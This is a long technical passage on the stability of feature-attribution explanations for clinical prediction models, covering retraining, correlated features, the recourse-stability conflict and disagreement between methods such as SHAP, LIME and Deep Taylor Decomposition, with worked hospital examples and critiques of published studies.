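The problem disappears if the model is smooth everywhere, including on impossible records. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that predictions with some features removed then keep the model's constant *L*, whether the program fills the gaps with fixed baseline values or with independently drawn background values. Conditional filling also requires the distribution of the absent features to change gradually as the known ones change, because two patients with slightly different creatinine draw their urea values from slightly different groups. The constant then rises to *L* + 2*BM*,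 where *B* limits the size of the predictions and *M* limits how fast that distribution can change.

Developers can also train a smoother model. Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer neural network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on how sharply its output could change with its input. With either limit, similar inputs more often received similar explanations. On images of handwritten digits, however, the strong limit reduced test accuracy from 97.6% to 80.9%, while the weak one reduced it to 96.9%. A hospital would have to check whether a smoother model still responded to clinically important cut-offs.

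### When explanations should differ

The lactate model's explanations are unstable but correct, because the model does treat patients at 3.9 and 4.1 differently. Giving both patients the average of their two attributions, +9 points, would make the explanations stable, but it would imply a predicted risk of 25% for both, when the model predicted 10% for one and 40% for the other.

When a method's attributions add up to the prediction, two patients whose predictions differ by Δ must have explanations at least Δ/√*n* apart in Euclidean distance, where *n* is the number of features. With nine features and a 30-point difference in risk, the explanations differ by at least 10 points. No such method can remove this part of the instability, because it comes from the model.

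Similar patients may need different explanations even when their predictions agree. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two inputs that differ only in the feature at the root of a decision tree. Suppose the root splits on lactate at 4, and the tree then uses age for patients below the cut-off and creatinine for those above it. Two patients with lactate levels of 3.9 and 4.1 might both have a predicted risk of 30%, one because of age and the other because of creatinine. Similar explanations would misdescribe how the tree reached at least one of these predictions. Zhou and colleagues add that explanations are still easier to understand when they change gradually from one input to the next, whether or not they are correct.

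Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the same question about their own test, and they thought the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model needs to see exactly how the inputs led to the output, including any erratic behaviour. But if the goal is to understand the disease as well as the model, the explanation should show which features matter consistently, so it should be at least as stable as the model and perhaps more stable.

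Smoothing explanations so that similar patients receive similar ones is risky at the bedside. A clinician deciding whether to trust a predicted risk of 40% would want to know that it depended on lactate being just over 4, because a slightly lower result on a repeat blood test could reduce the prediction to 10%. A smoothed explanation would hide this. If the cut-off makes no medical sense, the developers should change the model.

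Unstable explanations can also indicate that a prediction is fragile. Vascotto and colleagues trained three neural networks of different sizes on each dataset. On the credit-applicant dataset, the networks disagreed about the predicted class for 44% of people with unstable explanations and 18% of those with stable ones. There was no such difference on the cancer dataset, but it had only 50 test records.

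#### Explanations as advice

The conflict can be mathematically unavoidable if people use attributions as advice on how to change a prediction, known as *recourse*. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) require an attribution to point in a direction that would improve the outcome enough, whenever the person can make such a change. They prove that, for some models, no attribution method can do this and also change continuously from one person to the next. A method with a finite Lipschitz ratio at every point changes continuously, so it cannot meet the recourse requirement for these models either.

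A single feature is enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose a model predicts that falls are most likely among patients with moderate mobility, because bedbound patients don't walk and strong ones are steady. On a mobility scale from 0 to 10, the predicted risk is 30% at a score of 5 and drops by the square of the distance from 5, in percentage points. A patient can change their score by up to 2 and wants to cut the predicted risk by at least 3 percentage points. Below 4.75, only a lower score achieves this, so the attribution must be negative, and above 5.25, only a higher score does, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though a move either way would achieve the cut.

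The advice to become less mobile is medically absurd, and a clinician who reads attributions only as a description of the prediction is not asking for recourse. The theorem applies when the list of features is also used as a list of things to change, so it doesn't show that every faithful explanation must be unstable.

Fokkema and colleagues expect recourse and stability to conflict in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks, but not in linear classifiers when the aim is to reach a preferred class. They give recourse priority when the two conflict. One remedy they suggest is to report every direction that works instead of choosing one. They also warn against dismissing sudden changes in the explanation, because many people may be close to the points where these changes occur even if few are exactly on them.

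#### Comparing only patients whom the model treats alike

One option is to leave out pairs of patients with different predictions. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two inputs as similar only if they are close to each other and the model's scores for the predicted class are also close. They then measure the average distance between the explanations for these pairs. They tested this measure on three image datasets, one of them chest X-rays, with a well-trained and a badly trained model for each. An older measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two models, while their measure ranked them in the same order for both. They take this as evidence that their measure reflects the explanation method and not the quality of the model, though a consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct.

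For the lactate model, this rule would exclude the pair of patients at 3.9 and 4.1, and SHAP would appear perfectly stable. That result would be fair to SHAP but would poorly describe what clinicians see, so it would be better to report pairs with similar predictions separately from pairs with different predictions.

The details of the rule matter too. Vascotto and colleagues keep an altered record if the predicted class stays the same. With a cut-off of 50%, predicted risks of 10% and 40% both count as "survives", so this rule would keep the lactate pair. Kiourti and colleagues also require the same class, but in their examples they let the model's raw scores differ by up to 5. In a clinical risk model, a difference of 5 in log-odds could separate a risk of 8% from one of 92%.

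A model can arrive at the same prediction for two patients in different ways, as in the decision tree with two routes to 30%. If their explanations differ, comparing the predictions can't show whether the model processed the patients differently or the explanation method is at fault. For a tree, an analyst can check whether the two patients followed different branches. Neural networks have no equally simple check.

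More stable methods can also be less faithful. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the second most robust method but the least faithful. They leave open whether there is a general trade-off. A team choosing a method only by its stability score might have picked SmoothGrad.

### What counts as a similar patient

All these tests depend on a distance between patients, and there is no obvious way to define one for clinical records. Suppose one neighbour is ten years older than a patient and another has a lactate 2 mmol/L higher. On the raw numbers, the older neighbour is five times as far away. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, say 16 years for age and 1.6 mmol/L for lactate, changes the distances to 0.63 and 1.25, which makes the older neighbour closer.

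Yes-or-no features cause more trouble. If half the patients are male, sex has a standard deviation of 0.5, so changing it moves a record 2 units. If 5% of patients are on dialysis, changing that feature moves a record 4.6 units. A test with a radius of 0.5 would never compare patients who differed in either feature, so researchers should report that its result covers only small changes in the numerical features.

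Restricting the test to real patients avoids impossible records, but close neighbours are rare. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a radius of 0.1. For a normally distributed feature, about 1 in 18 pairs of patients are within 0.1 standard deviations of each other. For five independent features, fewer than one pair in a million is that close on all five. A hospital with 600 test patients would probably find no such pair, and would have to accept more distant neighbours or create artificial ones.

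Vascotto and colleagues tried two ways of creating neighbours for patients whose records mix numerical and categorical features. One adds random noise to the numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.05 by default, and gives each category a default 5% chance of switching at random. This is simple, but it could raise a patient's creatinine while lowering their urea. The other groups real records into clusters of about ten and picks a typical record from a nearby cluster. It then moves the patient's numbers about 5% of the way towards that record and gives each category a 5% chance of being copied from it.

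Explanations were more stable on average when neighbours were based on real records than when they were made by adding random noise. Some of the instability with random noise may therefore come from records unlike any in the data, although the two methods may also have changed the records by different amounts. The argument for realistic neighbours is that clinicians will meet patients like them, since a higher stability score does not in itself show that one way of choosing neighbours is better.

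Measurement error provides a more clinical scale for judging how similar two patients are. If repeat lactate tests on the same blood sample typically differ by 0.2 mmol/L, the hospital cannot reliably tell a patient at 3.9 from one at 4.1. A test of the explanations could vary each measurement by its known error, keep related measurements consistent and leave sex and dialysis status unchanged. If an explanation then changed substantially, it would depend on a difference too small for the laboratory to measure reliably. Categorical features need a separate test because changing a patient's dialysis status makes them a different kind of patient.

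Successive records of the same patient also give hospitals many real pairs of similar cases to compare. If two records an hour apart differ only by ordinary fluctuations, a clinician will expect similar explanations. But when a missing test result arrives, the explanation may change sharply even though the patient has not. For example, if nobody has ordered a lactate test, the model may receive the population median, which makes the patient's record look close to that of someone with a normal result until the real value replaces it.

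## Explanations after the model is retrained

Hospitals retrain risk models as new records come in, and developers usually train many versions before choosing one. Each version is a different model, so a patient's explanation can change even when the explanation method itself is not random.

Sometimes the explanation changes only because the predicted risk does. If the risk drops from 40% to 30% and the average stays at 15%, the sum of the SHAP attributions must fall by 10 percentage points. In other cases the risk stays the same, but the new model bases it on different features. The table shows both cases for the invented sepsis patient, in percentage points.

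| | First model | Retrained, same risk | Retrained, lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Lactate | +12 | +12 | +7.2 |
| Age | +8 | +8 | +4.8 |
| Creatinine | +4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| Urine output | +2 | +6 | +1.2 |
| Platelet count | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |

In the middle column, creatinine falls from third place to zero although the predicted risk is unchanged. In the last column, every feature keeps its rank and its share of the total. Yet the Euclidean distance from the first explanation is 5.7 points for the middle column and 6.1 for the last, so the last would look less stable if a study reported only distances. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the change in risk, or by comparing only models that give the patient about the same risk.

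### Why equally accurate models use different features

When features are correlated, training can produce different models that make the same predictions. The table adds a third model to the earlier creatinine and urea example. Half of all patients still have high creatinine and half have high urea, but 4% now have one high and the other normal. Each model starts from a risk of 10%, and the attributions use independent filling.

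| | Creatinine model | Mixed model | Urea model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added for high creatinine | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Points added for high urea | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Predicted risk, both high | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Attributions, both high | Creatinine +10, urea 0 | Creatinine +5, urea +5 | Creatinine 0, urea +10 |
| Predicted risk, only creatinine high | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The models agree on 96% of patients, so they would be almost equally accurate, and there is little basis in the training data for choosing between them. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, or the *Rashomon effect* after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Retraining can move the predicted risk of a patient with only one high value by 20 percentage points. For a patient with two high values, it can reverse the explanation while the predicted risk stays at 30%.

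Retraining with a different sample of patients, random seed or setting can produce a different model. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on creatinine, it removes most of the error that urea could have corrected, so later trees use urea less. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate that the model will use the feature chosen first 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, where ρ is their correlation. That is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. When they trained XGBoost on simulated data with that correlation, the ratio was 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula overstates the effect. Random forests train their trees independently, so a feature's early advantage in one tree doesn't carry over to the next.

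### How far a patient's predicted risk moves

The earlier way to measure changes in predictions is a bootstrap method from Riley and Collins (2023). Developers sample the training patients at random, allowing repeats, and build a new model on each sample. *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) gives 100 models as the recommended minimum. An *instability plot* shows each patient's risk under the original model against their risk under all the bootstrap models. If a patient's risk ranges from 10% to 60% across the bootstrap models, that prediction depends heavily on who happened to be in the training data.

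*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) summarises the same kind of variation in two numbers per patient. One is the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of the patient's predicted risks. The other is the *decision flip rate*, the share of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 90 of 100 models put a patient above the threshold, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a flip rate of about 18%. With 100 models, the rate can't go much above 50%.

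They trained each kind of model 100 times, either on new patients each time or on the same patients with a new random seed. The table gives averages for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, just below the threshold of about 53%.

| Model | What changed | Range, 500 training patients | Flip rate | Range, 5,000 training patients | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Patients | 26 points | 30% | 8 points | 10% |
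| Logistic regression | Seed | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | Patients | 49 points | 40% | 15 points | 16% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | Seed | 14 points | 6% | 9 points | 7% |

The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, at 73% with 500 new training patients each time. For neural networks, changing the seed produced little more than a quarter of the range that new patients did with 500 patients, and about 60% with 5,000, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. The simulation generated its outcomes from a logistic formula, which suits logistic regression. Even so, with 500 patients, two logistic regressions disagreed about the decision 30% of the time for this group, so choosing a simple model doesn't protect patients near the threshold.

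A patient's predicted risk can vary widely between retrained models without changing the decision. Miller and Blume repeated the experiment on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days, with a decision threshold of about 7%. The neural network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Someone whose predicted risk moves between 30% and 50% is always above the threshold, although a doctor might describe the outlook to the family very differently at 30% than at 50%.

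The patient with high creatinine and high urea would score perfectly on both diagnostics, because the predicted risk is 30% under all three models. The difference between the models would appear only when comparing their explanations.

### How far the explanation moves

Matijevic and Yau made that comparison for neural networks trained on bootstrap samples of GUSTO-I (40,830 patients), the Framingham heart study (4,434 people) and SUPPORT (9,103 seriously ill hospital patients). The Framingham networks predicted coronary heart disease from six features: sex, age, cholesterol, body mass index, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The two blood pressures were the two most important features in one network but were at the bottom of the ranking in some others.

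One network ranked both blood pressures at the top, so importance must have moved between blood pressure and the other features, not only between the two correlated blood pressures. These rankings are for whole networks, so they don't show how many individuals would have received a different explanation.

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations for individual patients across random seeds. On the Diabetes dataset, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background patients. They used the same training patients each time, and using different ones would probably have added to the disagreement.

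Developers can also unintentionally change the explanation when they tune a model. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of cancer data. Bensmail split the samples into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, trained 100 models that differed only in *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights.

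The penalty affects how a model splits weight between correlated genes. It depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 if two similar genes each have a weight of 1, but 4 if one has a weight of 2 and the other has 0. A strong penalty therefore leads the model to share weight between the genes, while under a weak one the split depends more on small differences between them in the training data.

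Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, yet their lists of the 50 most important genes had a Jaccard index of about 0.5. The gene HMGCS2 was on the strongly penalised models' list in 73 of the 100 divisions and never on the weakly penalised models' list. CCK was on the strongly penalised models' list in 2 divisions and on the weakly penalised models' list in 87.

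These differences followed a pattern that random noise would not produce. Of the twelve genes most typical of strongly penalised models, ten separated tumour from normal tissue in the same direction at most of the sites that supplied samples. Only five of the twelve genes most typical of weakly penalised models did so, and several of the others seemed to mark tissue type. Each explanation in the study is an average over 200 patients who were hard for a reference model to classify, so the results don't show which patients' explanations changed most.

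The choice of explanation method can change which model appears most stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), the chest X-ray paper mentioned earlier, compared three image networks at two stages of training. It measured how much the image regions highlighted by an explanation overlapped between the two stages. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable network, at 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, at 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3.

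Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that changed predictions wouldn't confuse the result. The predicted class therefore stayed the same for each image, but its probability could still change. The networks also became more accurate between the stages, so some of the change in the explanations may reflect learning. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the same network again from the start.

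Explanations of the creatinine and urea models depend on the method in the same way. For a patient with both values high, conditional filling gives creatinine +5.4 points under the creatinine model and +4.6 under the urea model, instead of +10 and 0. A study that used only conditional filling would show explanations of nearly the same size, although creatinine drops from first place to second.

### A claimed impossibility for feature rankings

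Caraker and colleagues argue that no method can fully solve this problem. Their theorem is about a ranking of features and uses three definitions.

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives it more importance.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

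If the features come in correlated groups, and if for any two features in a group one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second, then no ranking can have all three properties.

The creatinine and urea models illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say creatinine. If the ranking is stable, it also puts creatinine first for the urea model. But a ranking faithful to that model must put urea first, so the ranking cannot be both stable and faithful. The same conflict arises for the creatinine model if the ranking puts urea first.

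The proof by Caraker and colleagues depends almost entirely on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of two features. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, but that check doesn't show whether a hospital's own data meet the assumption. Correlation alone isn't enough to meet it. In one of their simulations, two correlated features changed places in about half of all comparisons when their effects on the outcome were equal, but never when one effect was three times the other, however strong the correlation. A hospital should therefore worry most about features that are both closely related and about equally useful.

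Such pairs seem to be common. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of features in as many as 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. The hardest pair to separate was the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which both measure size.

Tests with 50 retrained models asked how many a team must average to settle the order. If the average gap between two features is Δ and the gap varies from model to model with standard deviation σ, getting the order right 95% of the time takes about

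*M* = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. For perimeter and area, this gives about 120. After averaging 25 models, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time, which fits. After averaging 50, it never flipped, although the same theory predicts a wrong order about 14% of the time. A likely reason is that the tests drew from a pool of only 50 models. If each average used all 50, it would always be the same average.

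#### Whether the result covers single patients

The theorem is about global importance. Its proof would also work for a single patient if two good models ranked that patient's features in opposite orders. But an unstable ranking across the cohort doesn't establish that this happens for any given patient.

Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations for single patients are on average at least as unstable as the global ranking. They assume that averaging over patients reduces the noise without changing the gap between two features, which can easily be false. Suppose creatinine contributes 12 points and urea 4 for half the patients, and the reverse for the other half. Both features then have a global importance of 8. If one retraining adds half a point to creatinine's contribution for every patient and another subtracts half a point, the global order reverses between them, but no patient's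 order changes, because the two features stay at least 7.5 points apart for each patient.

### What the remedies give up

#### Grouping correlated features

A hospital could show creatinine and urea as one entry called "kidney function" and add up their attributions. For the patient with both values high, the total is +10 points under all three models, so the disagreement disappears. Caraker and colleagues suggest something similar for a lender that must explain why it refused a loan. The lender could cite income and the debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons, because retraining might otherwise change which one it names.

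When creatinine and urea are grouped, the clinician can no longer see which measurement the model used. If the urea result is a laboratory error, correcting it would lower the urea model's prediction by 20 points and leave the creatinine model's unchanged, but the grouped explanation is the same for both. Grouping can also hide large contributions that cancel, such as +6 from creatinine and −6 from urea. Someone also has to decide which features to group, and it isn't obvious whether moderately correlated ones, such as age and creatinine, belong together.

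Conditional filling has a similar effect without named groups. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional filling can't prevent reversals when two features have equal causal effects. But their experiment tested the SHAP software's interventional mode, which they acknowledge may not represent true conditional or causal attributions.

#### Averaging explanations over retrained models

A team can instead train the model many times and average the explanations. Caraker and colleagues average each feature's global importance, usually over 25 models, and leave the model in use unchanged. In simulations with correlations of 0.9, averaging cut the rate of reversals within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. An alternative that left features with overlapping confidence intervals unranked reached 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. Rerunning the explanation on bootstrap samples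 with a single model made no difference, because the model still relies on the same features.

Averaging alone doesn't settle the order of two interchangeable features. Their averages over 25 models will still differ slightly, and another 25 models would reverse them half the time, so the team needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error and treat the order as unsettled if the result is below 1.96.

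Even when the average ranking across retrained models is well established, the ranking in the hospital's own model can differ. Suppose creatinine leads urea by 1 point on average, and the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 25 models, the standard error is 0.4 and the test statistic is 2.5, so creatinine is clearly ahead on average. But if the gaps are normally distributed, urea ranks above creatinine in about 31% of individual models, possibly including the hospital's.

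Averaging one patient's signed attributions across retrained models can also give the wrong total, because the averages add up to the retrained models' mean prediction, not the deployed model's. If the deployed model predicts 40% and the retrained models predict 33% on average, the averaged attributions add up to 33% and don't explain the 40% the clinician sees.

The average also depends on which models go into it. Bensmail simulated researchers who averaged explanations over a range of penalties and then picked ten genes to study further. Each researcher did this twice with the same data, once with mostly strong penalties and once with only weak ones. Excluding genes that were important in every kind of model, the two shortlists shared an average of only 2.4 genes, although the models' average accuracies differed by just 0.06 points.

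With a more typical range of penalties, the closest single model contained 41 of the 50 genes on the averaged list. For 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the averaged list also combined genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any model the researcher had trained. Bensmail also rebuilt a published biomarker study and retrained its model on 20 resamples of the patients. In that test, the closest model contained only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list, and no gene on that list was important in all 20 models.

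#### Explaining an averaged model

The hospital could also run all the models for each patient and use the average of their predicted risks. The explanation then describes the prediction the clinician sees. Matijevic and Yau averaged 200 networks and got more stable predictions than from a single network, with similar accuracy. They argue that averaging sacrifices interpretability because each network uses the features differently.

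The Shapley values of an averaged prediction are exactly the average of the separate models' Shapley values, provided that all the models use the same background patients and the explanation is in probabilities. This is because the Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed weights. The averaged Shapley values therefore explain the averaged model. For example, the average of the creatinine and urea models responds to both features, and its explanation gives each +5 points when both are high.

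The average doesn't show the clinician where the networks disagree. If a feature adds 10 points in half the networks and subtracts 10 in the rest, its average attribution is zero, the same as for a feature no network uses. The hospital also has to maintain and explain 200 models. All 200 are trained on resamples of the same dataset, so an average built from another hospital's patients could still give different explanations.

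As a remedy, Matijevic and Yau train a single network with a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the bootstrap models. This reduced the average distance from the bootstrap median from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points on GUSTO-I and from 9.2 to 7.1 on SUPPORT, without a substantial change in accuracy. Some improvement was to be expected, because the penalty targets nearly the same quantity as this distance.

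The ordinary network in the GUSTO-I comparison was also an odd starting point, because its prediction differed significantly from the bootstrap median for 87% of patients. An ordinary network trained in the same way should differ that much for about 5%, so something other than chance may have set this one apart.

The evidence on explanations is weaker still. Matijevic and Yau compared the SHAP values of the penalised network with those of the ordinary one. They report correlations of 0.86 on GUSTO-I, 0.92 on Framingham and 0.53 on SUPPORT in their results section, but 0.89 and 0.97 for the first two in the abstract. None of these correlations measures how stable the explanations are after retraining. Measuring that would require training several penalised networks on different samples and comparing their explanations of the same patients.

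For someone who has to understand or debug the model in use, Caraker and colleagues suggest showing that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the values are unstable. For the patient with high creatinine and high urea, the display might show creatinine +10 and urea 0, with a note that creatinine's value ranges from 0 to +10 across equally accurate models. The clinician would have more to read, but could see both this model's SHAP values and how much they might have differed in another equally accurate model.

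## Different explanation methods applied to the same patient

Two explanation methods can give different explanations of the same model's prediction for one patient. Krishna and colleagues named this the *disagreement problem*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers also found that disagreement was common when they compared six methods on four datasets. In an online study, they gave 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

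### Deterioration and readmission in Australian hospitals

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, counted how often explanations agreed for individual hospital patients. One dataset covered adults on the wards of a Brisbane hospital, and the models predicted whether a patient would trigger a red-flag alert for deterioration in the next eight hours. The features were age, sex, length of stay, vital signs, and summaries of the vital signs such as the minimum and slope. The other dataset covered children in hospital in 2019 and 2020. Its models used earlier stays, medication, laboratory tests and demographic details to predict readmission within 30 days.

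For each dataset, the researchers trained an XGBoost model and a neural network and explained both with SHAP. They also explained the network with Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the features. This gave three explanations per patient in each of five runs.

| Explanations agree on | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
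| The leading feature | 84% of patients | 55% of patients |
| The top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| The top three | under 3% | not given |

A clinician would usually see the same leading feature for deterioration whichever explanation the hospital displayed, but the set of top three features would almost always differ. This test is strict because a single different feature counts as disagreement, so the lists may still have had a lot in common.

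The percentages don't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because only SHAP and DTD on the neural network explain the same model. The comparison with XGBoost also reflects any difference in the features the two models use.

The 84% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. SHAP ranked an administrative feature, such as length of stay, first for 37% of the patients XGBoost predicted correctly, while DTD did so for only 2.7% of those the network predicted correctly. If these were the same patients, SHAP and DTD would disagree on the top feature for at least 34% of them, and all three explanations could agree for at most 66%. The calculations may have covered different patients, however, because the models may have been correct for different ones. Agreement also fell slightly, to 82%, when the researchers counted any two summaries of the same vital sign as a match.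 A looser rule can't reduce agreement among the same patients, so the 84% is best treated as a rough figure.

Brankovic and colleagues checked the explanations against the hospital system's record of which vital sign set off each alert. The leading feature matched the trigger for 48% of patients when SHAP explained XGBoost, 69% when SHAP explained the network and 73% with DTD. When they left out patients whose leading feature was administrative, all three figures rose to between 75% and 80%, so most of the gap came from features such as length of stay. SHAP may still have explained XGBoost well. If XGBoost relied on length of stay, a faithful explanation should put it first, even though length of stay can't trigger an alert.

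The researchers compared signs only for SHAP, because DTD gives no negative values. These results therefore compare SHAP explanations across models and training runs, not across explanation methods.

| Share of features with the same sign over five runs | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Leading feature | 99% | 97% |
| Top five | 86% | 75% |
| All features | 58% | 41% |

The drop further down the list would be expected if the less important features have attributions close to zero. How bad 41% is depends on how agreement was calculated, which the paper describes only briefly. If the signs were random, two explanations would agree half the time, but all five runs would agree only about 6% of the time.

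### What the correct predictions leave out

The patient-level analysis covered only patients whose deterioration or readmission the model had correctly predicted. It left out false alarms, missed cases and patients the model correctly predicted would stay well. Clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is correct when they receive it, and they may want an explanation to help them spot a false one.

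Suppose 30% of a hospital's alerts are correct, and the explanation methods agree on the leading feature for 84% of the correct alerts but only 50% of the false alarms. They would then agree on about 60% of all alerts. The false-alarm figure is invented, but agreement could plausibly be lower for false alarms. A patient whose oxygen saturation is already very low is easy to predict correctly and has an obvious leading feature, whereas a false alarm may come from several small contributions that different methods rank differently.

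Brankovic and colleagues are cautious about using the explanations for treatment. They want different methods to agree, changes in the inputs to change the model's output, and the results to match what happens to real patients. They also suggest that an explanation that is right only half the time could help a clinician who knows little about the patient, but they didn't test this with clinicians.

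### Cohort rankings in diabetes and hepatitis C

Later studies have compared methods for other diseases, but the disagreements they report can be about individual patients or about averages over a cohort. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, studied the same two prediction tasks and state plainly that they compared only totals over whole datasets. Two studies from 2026 are easier to misread on this point.

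In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) combined 353,680 records from a clinical dataset and an American telephone survey. They ranked 12 features by SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, the loss of accuracy from shuffling one feature's values among the patients. They report a highest rank correlation between methods of 0.1086 in their introduction but give different figures in their abstract.

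| Methods compared | Correlation in the abstract | Correlation calculated from the published ranks |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 0.242 | 0.109 |
| LIME and permutation importance | 0.149 | −0.296 |
| SHAP and permutation importance | −0.456 | −0.451 |

The published p-values fit the last column, so a maximum of about 0.11 appears to be right.

That figure describes cohort rankings. Each method produced a single list, and LIME's came from 150 test patients. The methods could agree for most patients and still produce different rankings, because a few patients with very large attributions can dominate one method's average. Permutation importance can't be compared patient by patient, because it isn't calculated for individuals. The correlation is also imprecise despite the 353,680 records, because it compares only 12 features. Kishore and Navaneethan acknowledge that it would have to exceed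 0.576 to differ significantly from zero.

They nevertheless propose a warning for individual patients, which appears when a feature's SHAP and permutation ranks differ by more than three places. In their evaluation, every patient assessed by the main model gets warnings for the same ten features, although the published ranks would justify only eight. A clinician therefore can't use the warnings to judge whether a particular patient is unusual, but the suggested wording implies otherwise by describing high blood pressure as "unusually important for this patient".

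Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five kinds of model on 615 records to distinguish blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. For each model, Alalawi compared SHAP's top five features, averaged over 50 test patients and all four classes, with LIME's top five, which came from one representative patient per class. The overlap, which Alalawi calls a practical heuristic, is therefore between a list for a cohort and a list for one patient.

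The lists shared one to four features, with an average of 2.5 for logistic regression and 4.0 for the random forest. Two lists of five features drawn at random from 12 would share 2.1 on average, so the logistic regression result is barely above chance. Random lists would share four or more only 4.5% of the time, so the random forest result is stronger evidence of agreement.

Some of the mismatches between LIME and SHAP come from using one SHAP list for every class. For the hepatitis patient under XGBoost, age was the only feature on LIME's list that was missing from SHAP's. It was missing only because SHAP's list averaged over all four classes. In the SHAP ranking for hepatitis alone, age came second.

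Alalawi's comparison across models also uses cohort rankings. Rankings from the three tree-based models had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with one another, while pairs that included logistic regression or a support vector machine had correlations of 0.52 to 0.70. Alalawi used fixed settings so that any difference would come from the kind of model, but explained the tree models with TreeSHAP and the other two with Kernel SHAP, with 30 K-Means centres as background. Part of the gap could come from this difference in explanation method.

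Neither study shows how often SHAP and LIME disagree for individual patients. The Dutch breast cancer study is a better guide because it compared the signs of their feature-importance values for each test-set patient on a single model.

### Correct answers to different questions

Even perfectly calculated explanations can disagree, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk if lactate is above 4 mmol/L and 10% otherwise, and one patient in ten is above 4. LIME's top range for lactate starts lower, so only 40% of the artificial values it draws in that range are above 4. For a patient with a lactate of 4.5, the methods give these results:

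| Method | What it measures | Result for lactate |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Difference from the average prediction of 12% | +18 points |
| LIME | Average prediction in the patient's range minus the average in the other ranges | +8 points |
| Gradient | Change in the prediction for a tiny change in lactate | 0 |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling lactate among all patients | One figure for the cohort; shuffling changes 18% of predictions |

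All four are correct. A clinician who wants to know why this patient's risk is above average needs the SHAP value.

DTD has no negative values, so it can't show that a feature lowered the predicted risk. SHAP might rank a normal platelet count second because it lowers the predicted risk by 10 points, while DTD may put a different feature second.

Correlated features add to the disagreement. In the diabetes study, high blood pressure ranked first under SHAP and last under permutation importance. Kishore and Navaneethan plausibly suggest that after the program shuffles blood pressure, the model can recover much of the information from related features such as high cholesterol. They also argue that shuffling mostly swapped identical filled-in values between patients, but this conflicts with their description of the data, in which the 72% of people who came from the survey had real answers about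 blood pressure.

### Agreement as a reason for trust

If disagreement is a warning, agreement might seem to be a reason for trust. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, develop this idea from the philosophy of science, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all reach it. Their main condition is

*d*(*X*(*z*), φ(*X̂*(*z*))) < ε.

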